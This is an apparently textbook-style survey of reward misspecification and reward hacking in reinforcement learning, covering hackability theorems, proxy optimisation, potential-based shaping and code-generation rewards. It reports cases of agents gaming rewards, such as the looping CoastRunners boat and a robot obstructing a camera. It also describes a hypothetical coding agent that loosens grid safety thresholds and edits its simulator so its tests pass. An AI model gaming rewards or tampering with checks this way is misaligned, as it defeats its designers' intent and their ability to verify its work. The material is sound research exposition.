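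A fixed penalty for each damaged parcel can't reproduce this preference. With a penalty above 25, the careful shift has the highest return, and below 25 the fast one does. At exactly 25 every mixture ties, as the warehouse policies did at b = 2. The designer would need to impose the limit separately from the reward.

Attitudes to risk can cause a different problem, which a more detailed state solves. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the designer strongly dislikes variation in the total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can produce this behaviour only if the state records what the agent first received.

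### Omitting and merging

Even when a suitable reward exists, designers usually write a shorter one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives the example of a household robot that decides whether to clean each of three rooms. The designer can shorten the robot's reward by leaving out some rooms or by ignoring differences in how much the rooms matter. The table gives the rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

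| True reward | Proxy reward | Is the proxy safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | The missing room is worth no more than either room that counts |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | The attic alone earns more than the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, and no single room is worth more than 2 |
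| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | The attic and bedroom earn 2 but are worth 2.5, while the kitchen earns 1 but is worth 3 |

In this example, leaving things out is harmless if together they matter no more than any one thing the reward includes. Few real tasks meet this condition. The warehouse reward leaves out the condition of the fish, which matters more to the designer than storing one more box of screws.

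The formal definition compares two reward functions on a given set of policies in a given environment. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under the two functions. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the return under one function and worsens it under the other. If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. With b = 1, the warehouse reward and the designer's true reward are hackable, because switching from the designer's plan to making only near trips raises the proxy return but lowers the true return by leaving the fish in the warm.

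The two safe proxies in the table are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has an expected proxy return of 0.5 and an expected true return of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the second robot's behaviour to the first's therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

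Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if a policy change that increases the expected proxy return never decreases the expected true return. They prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A simplified reward that ranks policies differently can therefore be hacked, except in that second case.

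This is because returns are linear in visit counts. With b = 1 and b = 2, the warehouse reward gives returns of N + 2F and N + 3F. If a robot with a few idle steps gives up five near trips and makes two more far trips, the first return falls by 1 and the second rises by 1, so the two versions are hackable with respect to each other.

The same argument works for any two reward functions that rank policies differently. On the graph of N against F, each function has its own set of parallel lines of equal return. If the two sets are not parallel, some direction raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other. Random policies fill the whole region, so the agent can move a little way in that direction from any point inside it. The proof extends this to any number of states and actions.

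Restricting attention to good policies doesn't help, because the policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return also fill a region. Requiring the agent to be nearly deterministic doesn't help either. However, for any finite set of policies with at least two different visit counts, there is a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward or constant. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. The resulting proxy gives those two policies equal return without reversing the order of any pair.

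A designer who simplifies a reward function can't freely choose which policies it ranks equally. An example with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. For one possible ranking of them, a reward function can make the two worst policies tie while keeping the others in order, but no useful reward function can do the same for the middle two. Any reward function that makes three of the policies tie makes all four tie.

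Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is giving a low return to some complicated and wonderful policy. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward ignores that outcome. The definition also ignores how much the proxy and the true reward disagree, and how likely training is to reach a policy where they do. A hackable proxy may therefore cause no trouble, although using an unhackable one does rule out reward hacking.

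### When omitted things compete for resources

Predicting actual harm requires more assumptions about the world. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of quantities, such as parcels delivered or hours of inspection, and assume that people want more of each. The quantities compete for limited resources, so having less of one makes room for more of another. The proxy increases with some quantities and does not depend on the rest.

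Their first theorem shows that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every quantity the proxy ignores is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and use the resources to increase something in the proxy, so it would not have finished optimising.

Suppose the warehouse robot has 100 units of battery charge a day to divide between moving parcels and inspecting them for leaks. The designer values each activity at the square root of the charge it receives, but the proxy counts only moving parcels.

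| Stage | Charge for moving | Charge for inspecting | Unused | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 11 |
| After using the spare charge | 64 | 36 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| After taking charge from inspection | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first, optimising the proxy also raises the true value, because the robot uses charge that was going to waste. The true value gets close to its maximum of about 14.1, which requires an equal split. After that, the proxy can improve only if the robot inspects less, and the true value ends up lower than at the start. A designer who checked halfway through would conclude that the proxy was working.

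Reducing something to its minimum may not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when optimisation makes people worse off overall. They assume, following economics, that each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before and requires people to give up more of other things. Under these assumptions, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level if one of the ignored quantities can fall far enough.

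The theorem applies to things that people value, that the reward leaves out, and that use the same resources as the things it includes. It doesn't apply if leaking parcels also slow the robot down, because the robot then has a reason to inspect them even though the reward doesn't mention inspection. It also doesn't apply if inspection uses a separate battery.

Naming everything people value is not enough either. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a proxy does harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's suggestion to look at proxies that depend on every quantity people value but are simpler than the true values. It studies an agent that wants more of everything people want but makes different trade-offs.

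Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that buys ingredients on a fixed budget, where both the number of meals and customer satisfaction matter. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. The Pareto frontier is the curve of possible results where neither quantity can be increased without reducing the other. They prove that any point on this curve could be the best result for some proxy that increases with both quantities. That includes the end of the curve where the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

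An agent of this kind at least wastes nothing, because it always ends up on the frontier. The worst result it can produce is the worst point on that frontier. If the owner would accept every efficient way of running the restaurant, the wrong trade-off does little harm.

Cross and colleagues also look at proxies that match the true values almost everywhere. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent's proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1, so the agent causes the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a proxy could be right about all but one and still lead to the worst outcome.

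These results show that harmful proxies exist but not how often training produces them. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the requirements on them are strict. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, and their model doesn't include one.

### How much the designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. It considers consequentialist rewards, which depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieves it. They are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. The risk is that the agent can also choose methods the designer would never have considered.

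Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference values, both measured by the true reward. The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably fall over, which is useless but does little damage. The primordial value is the best expected result from a highly capable agent that maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants, so this value is usually much lower than the contemporary value.

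A safety threshold V lies somewhere between the two, and any result below it counts as catastrophic. The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are, between V and a small number ε. This number is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result that produces it. Written out in bits,

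D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

The division by p arises because the designer writes the reward before knowing which outcomes will be possible. In a simplified version of the proof, each outcome is randomly assigned to one of 1/p groups, and only one group turns out to be available. The reward has to identify a good outcome in every group, so it needs 1/p times as much information as it would for a single group.

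Suppose V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, so D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A handful of rewards would take up far less than that, but a dataset of human judgements could easily be that large. Reducing ε to one in a billion only raises D to about 14 bits.

Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs. Describing one record might take terabytes, and a plan for every contingency might need millions or billions of such records. But the theorem concerns only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is much less if safe outcomes are common. The argument therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare among all possible ones.

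It also depends on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would then learn nothing about the next one. Human preferences are related across outcomes, and learning a reward from examples relies on this. A second theorem lets outcomes in the same group share a reward, but it still assumes that rewards are independent between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this kind of generalisation wouldn't help their coding agent much, and they leave other kinds to future work.

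The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment, maximises the proxy perfectly and never receives a correction. Designers can change the last assumption, and Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent works.

A less capable agent can do well even with a poor proxy. To show this, they start from a mixture of the best uninformed policies and let the agent move away from it at a cost:

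maximise λ × (expected proxy return) − (distance from the starting mixture)

The distance is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ measures how hard the agent optimises. The agent stays near its starting point when λ is close to zero and does whatever gives the highest proxy return when λ is large. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better result than the contemporary value, provided only that some of the starting policies have a chance of being better than others.

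They call this Goldilocks' law. A proxy with a little information ranks pairs of ordinary policies correctly slightly more often than not, so a small shift towards the policies it favours helps on average. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, and a designer would still have to find the right λ without being able to measure the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that changing the reward usually fixes them. They worry about what happens when agents become more capable. They imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so its code still passes. The designer could add a rule against either trick but could not list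 every trick in advance.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later revised their account of what counts as a catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They call the kind of definition they used in an early version of the first paper "problematic". It relied on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which isn't obvious and varies between environments.

The new definition also has two reference values. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as one in which the state of the world is random at every step. Formally, this course of events follows the distribution that the shortest computer program can describe. For a number η between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

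V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

With η = 0, any result worse than not using the agent is η-catastrophic, including a robot knocking over a vase. With η = 1, a result is η-catastrophic only if it loses everything that made the existing situation better than a random one. In a small grid example with a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, a result of 3.9 or less would be 0.5-catastrophic.

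A more intuitive example is a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. A short program can describe a world of random blocks or a world of empty air, but not a city, so ending up in either world would mean losing the city. Marklund and colleagues contrast this with the worst case, which for one imaginary player is a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. An agent with the wrong goal is unlikely to build that by accident.

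This definition gives a clearer standard for harm than hackability, which, as Marklund and colleagues point out, doesn't indicate whether the resulting behaviour is good or bad. But the definition doesn't change how likely catastrophe is. The bound in the first paper uses the primordial value, so it doesn't necessarily hold under the new definition.

### A reward that depends on a camera

The reward functions so far have depended directly on the state of the world, but in practice a program often calculates the reward from cameras, scanners or logs. The reward then also leaves out anything these instruments miss. In 2015, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed an example in which a robot on a small grid is supposed to push exactly one block into a hole. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the run when it detects a block going in. If the robot first obstructs the camera's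 view with a block, it can keep pushing more blocks into the hole.

*DQN agent in toy control problem*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, describes a working version. The grid has five rows, seven columns and six blocks, with the hole in the bottom right corner. Each block that goes in earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Armstrong had suggested 0.99, but that made learning much slower. The run ends when a block goes in while the rest of the bottom row is empty. It also ends after 1,000 steps, because the robot can push blocks but not pull them and might leave them all stuck against the walls.

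The robot starts directly above a block in the last column and can push it into the hole with three moves down, for an expected reward of 0.8. Alternatively, it can take four moves to push a different block into the bottom row, four to return and three to push the original block in. The run continues because the bottom row isn't empty, and four more moves push in the block that was in the way, for an expected reward of 1.6 in 15 moves. Using all six blocks before the run ended would give an expected reward of 4.8.

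The programmers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each action. Within 3,000 actions, it seemed to have learned to push a block into the hole. By 30,000, it seemed to push a block into the bottom row first, which it would have to do to obstruct the camera. According to the page, "it's hard to tell what the DQN is thinking".

The evidence that the agent learned to block the camera is weak. The bottom row also leads to the hole, so a robot might push a block there just to slide it along the row and in. The page doesn't report how many blocks went in during each run, a count that would have settled the question. A total reward of 2 or more in a single run would mean that the robot got a block past the camera.

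## Extra payments that help learning, and payments that can be collected repeatedly

A reward function can rank every policy correctly and still be very hard to learn from. If success takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million runs. Researchers call the difficulty of reaching a first success the exploration problem. After a success, the learning algorithm still has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. Designers often respond by adding rewards along the way, and agents sometimes collect those rewards instead of doing the task.

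### Why a reward for success alone is slow to learn from

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared reward functions on a row of 60 squares. The agent starts at the left end, moves one square left or right at each step and finishes at the right end. The direct route takes 59 steps, but an agent moving at random would take about 3,500 on average. The discount factor is 0.95. Under all three reward functions in the table, moving right is the best choice in every square.

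| Reward function | Action gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0485 |
| 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0509 |

The action gap is the difference between the expected return of the best action and that of the next best. At the start of the row, a reward of 1 at the goal is worth only 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. Wasting one step reduces this by 5%, so the gap is 0.0024, which small errors in the agent's estimates can easily hide. With a penalty of −1 at every step, wasting a step adds another −1 at the end of the journey. Discounted to the start, that is −0.0485, so the gap is 20 times larger.

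Step penalties also help with exploration. Many learning algorithms start with an estimate of zero for every action. If only the goal earns anything, the estimates stay at zero until the agent reaches it by chance. With a penalty, the actions the agent has tried soon have negative estimates, so it prefers untried ones. In a 1993 analysis of tasks without randomness, cited by Sowerby and colleagues, Koenig and Simmons found that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states if only the goal earns a reward. With step penalties, it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

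Sowerby and colleagues also measured how far ahead an agent has to look, using a reward function's subjective discount, which is the lowest discount factor at which the intended behaviour is still the best. They generated about 10 million random reward functions for the grid with exits of +1 and −1, and about 5,000 of these led to the intended policy. Agents learned from those 5,000 at very different speeds, and a low subjective discount reliably predicted fast learning.

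Rewarding subgoals didn't always help. When every third square in the row gave −0.7 instead of −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. Rewards that increased towards the goal worked much better than equal ones. Sowerby and colleagues also computed a separate reward for each square, and every reward before the goal was negative, which keeps the agent from preferring an intermediate square to the goal. Their method requires knowing the right action in every state, so it can help explain what makes a reward easy to learn from but can't help a designer who doesn't know the solution.

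### When the extra payment becomes the task

A shaping reward is a payment that a designer adds to help the agent learn, rather than to state the task. Suppose the warehouse designer finds that a new robot spends most of its time wandering around without a parcel, and adds a payment p for each parcel it lifts. The robot can now lift a parcel, put it back on the dock and lift it again. This takes 2 steps and earns p, while a trip to the near bay takes 4 steps and earns 1 + p. If p is more than 1, the robot earns the most by lifting the same parcel all day.

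With a smaller payment of p = 0.5, the robot still delivers parcels, but it can collect the lifting payment more often by making shorter trips. The far bay is better only if (1.5 + b)/12 is more than 1.5/4, so the bonus b must now exceed 3 instead of 2.

The original warehouse reward would have a similar loophole without the rule that each parcel is rewarded only once. The robot could take one parcel to the far bay, then lift it and set it down again every 2 steps. The table shows the results for b = 1 and a short shift of 70 steps that ends with the robot back at the dock.

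| Policy | Parcels stored | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Set one parcel down in the far bay 30 times | 1 | 60 |
| Make 17 trips to the near bay | 17 | 17 |
| Follow the designer's plan (11 near, 2 far) | 13 | 15 |

The trip to the far bay takes 12 steps, which leaves 58 steps for another 29 set-downs worth 2 each.

The designer can close the loophole by charging for removals. Lifting a parcel out of the near bay now costs 1, and lifting one out of the far bay costs 2. Every payment for a parcel that later leaves a bay has a matching charge, so the rewards for the whole shift add up to

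(parcels in the near bay at the end) + 2 × (parcels in the far bay at the end)

The robot that keeps moving one parcel now has a return of 2, the same as if it had left the parcel alone. The best policy is once again to make 17 near trips. This repair removes the loop but gives the robot no reason to keep the fish cold.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their description of the agent riding around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on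 the way back. Some later accounts say that it circled the goal instead.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell reported another well-known case, a soccer robot, in 1999. According to Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, the agent received an extra reward for getting the ball and learned to "vibrate" against it, touching it again and again without trying to score. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle case.

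The best documented of the three examples is the boat that circled for points, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish a boat race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. According to OpenAI, finishing the course normally can't produce a score that high.

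The boat game's makers added the targets for human players, who mostly want to race anyway, not to help a learning algorithm. But as with the bicycle, the agent could return to a position where it earned the reward again, and it lost less by going back than it gained from the reward.

### Payments that cancel out

In the same 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell gave a general way to add payments without creating such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any rough measure of how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

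F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the agent receives the increase in potential when it moves to a better state and pays it back if it returns.

Klassen's example is a row of four squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move to the right. A step right then gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. With no discounting or time limit, the agent can always increase its total reward by going back and forth once more before finishing.

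If the four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step right still earns 2, but a step left earns −4. A step right and back earns −2 in total, the same as without shaping. If the goal has a potential of 0, the last move earns 100 − 9 = 91. The direct route then has a return of 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as its return under the original rewards, 100 − 3.

The theorem says that adding a shaping reward of this form never changes which policies are best. To prove it, take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The shaping reward for the move out of state sₜ contributes the following to the return:

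γᵗ × (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)

The next move contributes −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), which cancels the first term on the right. Every potential between the first state and the last cancels in this way. If G is the original return and G′ the shaped one, then

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term disappears if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the run never ends, rewards are discounted and the potentials are bounded. This leaves G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent's choices don't affect the state it starts in, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The best policies therefore stay the best, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the ranking of all the other policies stays the same too.

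The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the warehouse designer sets a potential of 2 whenever the robot is carrying a parcel and 0 otherwise. The robot receives 2 for lifting a parcel, and 2 less than the usual payment for setting it down. In a full shift of 840 steps with b = 1, the robot still has a return of 210 if it makes 210 near trips, but it has a return of 209 + 2 = 211 if it makes 209 trips and then stands at the dock holding a parcel. The best policy is now to leave the last parcel undelivered. To prevent this, the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of the shift, whatever the robot is holding.

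The ideal potential for a state is its value, the best return the agent can expect from there. The agent would then need to look only one step ahead, because the best action would earn zero on average and any worse one would earn less. Designers can't usually calculate this value, but a rough estimate may be good enough. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the agent has to collect five things in order, the potential can increase by a fifth of the estimated journey length each time it collects one. This gives the agent a reward for each subgoal that it can't earn again by going back.

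### What the theorem doesn't promise

The theorem preserves only the original ranking of policies. If a policy that produces warm fish ranks above one that produces cold fish before shaping, it still does afterwards.

Shaping with a potential doesn't guarantee faster learning. Parr notes that a bad potential can slow learning down, because the agent wastes its exploration on states that only look promising. He also notes that shaping with a potential is equivalent to using that potential as the learning algorithm's initial estimate of each state's value. The agent can correct a bad initial estimate with enough experience.

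Setting the final potential to zero can make shaping less useful. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that give no reward until the agent reaches the goal. Every run that starts in the same state and ends without reaching the goal then has the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), however close the agent came. Shaping can still help an algorithm that learns from individual steps, but an algorithm that uses only each run's total return gets no new information from it. The paper therefore drops the condition to get a stronger effect on learning speed, accepting that the best policy may change.

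Parr also describes the converse of the theorem. If a shaping reward doesn't come from a potential, it changes the best policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all of them. For example, the payment of 0.5 for lifting a parcel doesn't come from a potential, but the near trips are still the best policy when b = 1. A designer has good reason to use only shaping rewards that come from potentials, unless they know the environment well enough to check other payments individually.

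The proof also assumes that the potential stays the same and that the agent receives exactly the rewards the formula gives. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many current systems revise their shaping rewards during training, as the agent's estimates and the available feedback change. Clipping can cause problems even when the potential is fixed. If the training code limits rewards to between −1 and 1, a step right in Klassen's example gives a reward of 1 instead of 2, and a step left gives −1 instead of −4. The agent then loses nothing by going back and forth, even though the designer chose the potentials correctly.

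### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a very small extra reward can distract an agent. People value some states for their own sake and others only because they lead to those states. The paper's example has one state of each kind and a third where the agent spends most of its time. The agent can choose "move" or "stay", and people want the highest average reward per step.

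| State | True reward | After "move" | After "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Intermediate state with probability ε, otherwise no change | No change |
| Intermediate state | −1 | Goal | No change |
| Goal | M | Common state | Common state |

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. On average, an agent that always moves spends 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns a total reward of 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

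Suppose the proxy reward gives 1 in the intermediate state instead of −1, perhaps to encourage the agent to go there. Under the proxy, always moving earns 101 every 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible result.

In general, staying is better whenever the payment is more than εM/(1 + ε). The rarer the chances to reach the goal, the smaller the payment needed to make staying better.

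| Probability ε of leaving the common state | Best true average per step (M = 100) | Payment above which the agent stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.25 | 9.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.100 |

Marklund and colleagues focus on proxies that mix a state's reward with its value. In the example with ε = 0.01, the intermediate state has a true reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than that of the common state because the goal is one step away. A proxy made of 98% reward and 2% value leaves the best policy unchanged, but one made of 97% reward and 3% value makes the agent stay in the intermediate state. Their theorem shows that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, the agent ends up in that state if M is large enough and ε small enough.

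A designer can mix the two by adding rewards for progress by hand. Systems that learn a reward function from people's choices can also mix them. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A common method of reward learning assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour only by the rewards within it. If people also consider what the clip leads to, and each clip covers a single move, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

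They describe two properties that make an environment vulnerable. States with high reward are hard to visit often, and the agent can repeatedly visit other states that have high value but low reward. Their practical example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It could finish the level only once, because that ends the game.

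Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often involves resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the learned reward function gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by curing the patient. The theorem covers only the three-state example. They leave a more general result to future work, and say that their definition of mixing is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

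The problem arises when the agent is rewarded repeatedly for being in a promising state. If the designer used the same values as potentials, the agent would be rewarded for entering the intermediate state but not for staying there. Marklund and colleagues mention a result by Knox and others that is consistent with this. A reward equal to the advantage of each action (how much worse it is than the best one) keeps the same best policies, but Knox and others found that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the reward only approximated the advantage.

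### Tuning the reward by trial and error

Most designers adjust their rewards until the agent does well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function this way. They then tested whether a reward function that works well in one training setup works in another.

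Booth and colleagues used the Hungry-Thirsty game, where the aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward function in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tested 5,196 reward functions, training ten agents with each in every setup, and ranked the functions by how long the agents had spent not hungry during training.

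The rankings had little in common. Booth and colleagues compared them with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor or the learning rate. One reward function gave agents 0.1 when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 400,000 training steps with this function, for example, agents were not hungry for about 94,000 steps on average with a discount factor of 0.8, but for fewer than 13,000 with 0.99.

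Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested 107 reward functions with four algorithms. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the other. They call a reward function overfit if it does better than an alternative in the setup where the designer tested it but worse across the range of possible setups.

In a test of whether this happens to people, 30 experts each had an hour to train the best agent they could for the game. All but one were students, mostly working on PhDs. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. A simple reward of 1 for each step spent not hungry would have worked with every algorithm on offer, yet 97% of the experts added something to it. On average, each expert tried about four reward functions.

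Booth and colleagues checked for overfitting among 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest version of the game. Of these, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. One participant's rejected function scored about 138,000 with a particular algorithm, while the submitted one scored about 1,000. The test is fairly loose, because participants may have used a different algorithm that worked better with their final choice. It does show that a good result in one setup is weak evidence of how a reward function will do in others.

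This experiment is the one from Knox's lecture. Overfitting is a separate problem from the faulty reward functions he described there. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards would add up over time. One expert warned that an agent might collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a function that gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty.

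The results come from a single small game. If they hold more widely, they also affect research on learning algorithms. When a researcher tunes a reward function for one algorithm and then uses it to test another, the second may look worse just because the reward doesn't suit it.

### Partial credit for code

Training language models to write code involves the same choice between a sparse reward and a more frequent one. The usual reward is 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Several recent systems use the pass rate instead, so a program that passes 8 of 10 tests gets 0.8. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards, with everything else held equal, in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*.

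Li and colleagues trained three open-weight language models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. For each training problem, the model writes 16 answers. The algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. They used two versions of this method, GRPO and RLOO, which calculate the comparison differently. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

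| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit gave the first model a faster start with GRPO, but the advantage disappeared as training went on. The final differences were small, and with 16 attempts the all-or-nothing reward was ahead by about 2 points in every row. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did using the pass rate for the first third of training and then switching to all-or-nothing.

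The pass rate did provide more information. Among groups of 16 answers that did not all score the same, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. To see what the model learned from those scores, Li and colleagues collected 392 problems for which a stronger model could supply a correct solution but none of the model's own 16 answers passed every test. They applied one small training update and measured whether it made the correct solution more likely. On average, the pass-rate reward hardly changed the correct solution's probability.

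A likely reason emerged when DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, compared each failed answer with the correct solution. Some answers used the right approach and needed only a small fix, while others used the wrong algorithm or were too slow. In 318 of the 392 problems, the group contained both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best answer that was too slow or used the wrong algorithm passed more tests than the best answer that needed only a small fix. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), the update made at least one unhelpful answer more likely and at least one helpful answer less likely.

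In one problem, the program had to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One answer multiplied everything together and then divided, which produces enormous numbers. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another answer was closer to the correct solution but contained a mistake and scored lower. The update therefore favoured an approach that could never pass every test.

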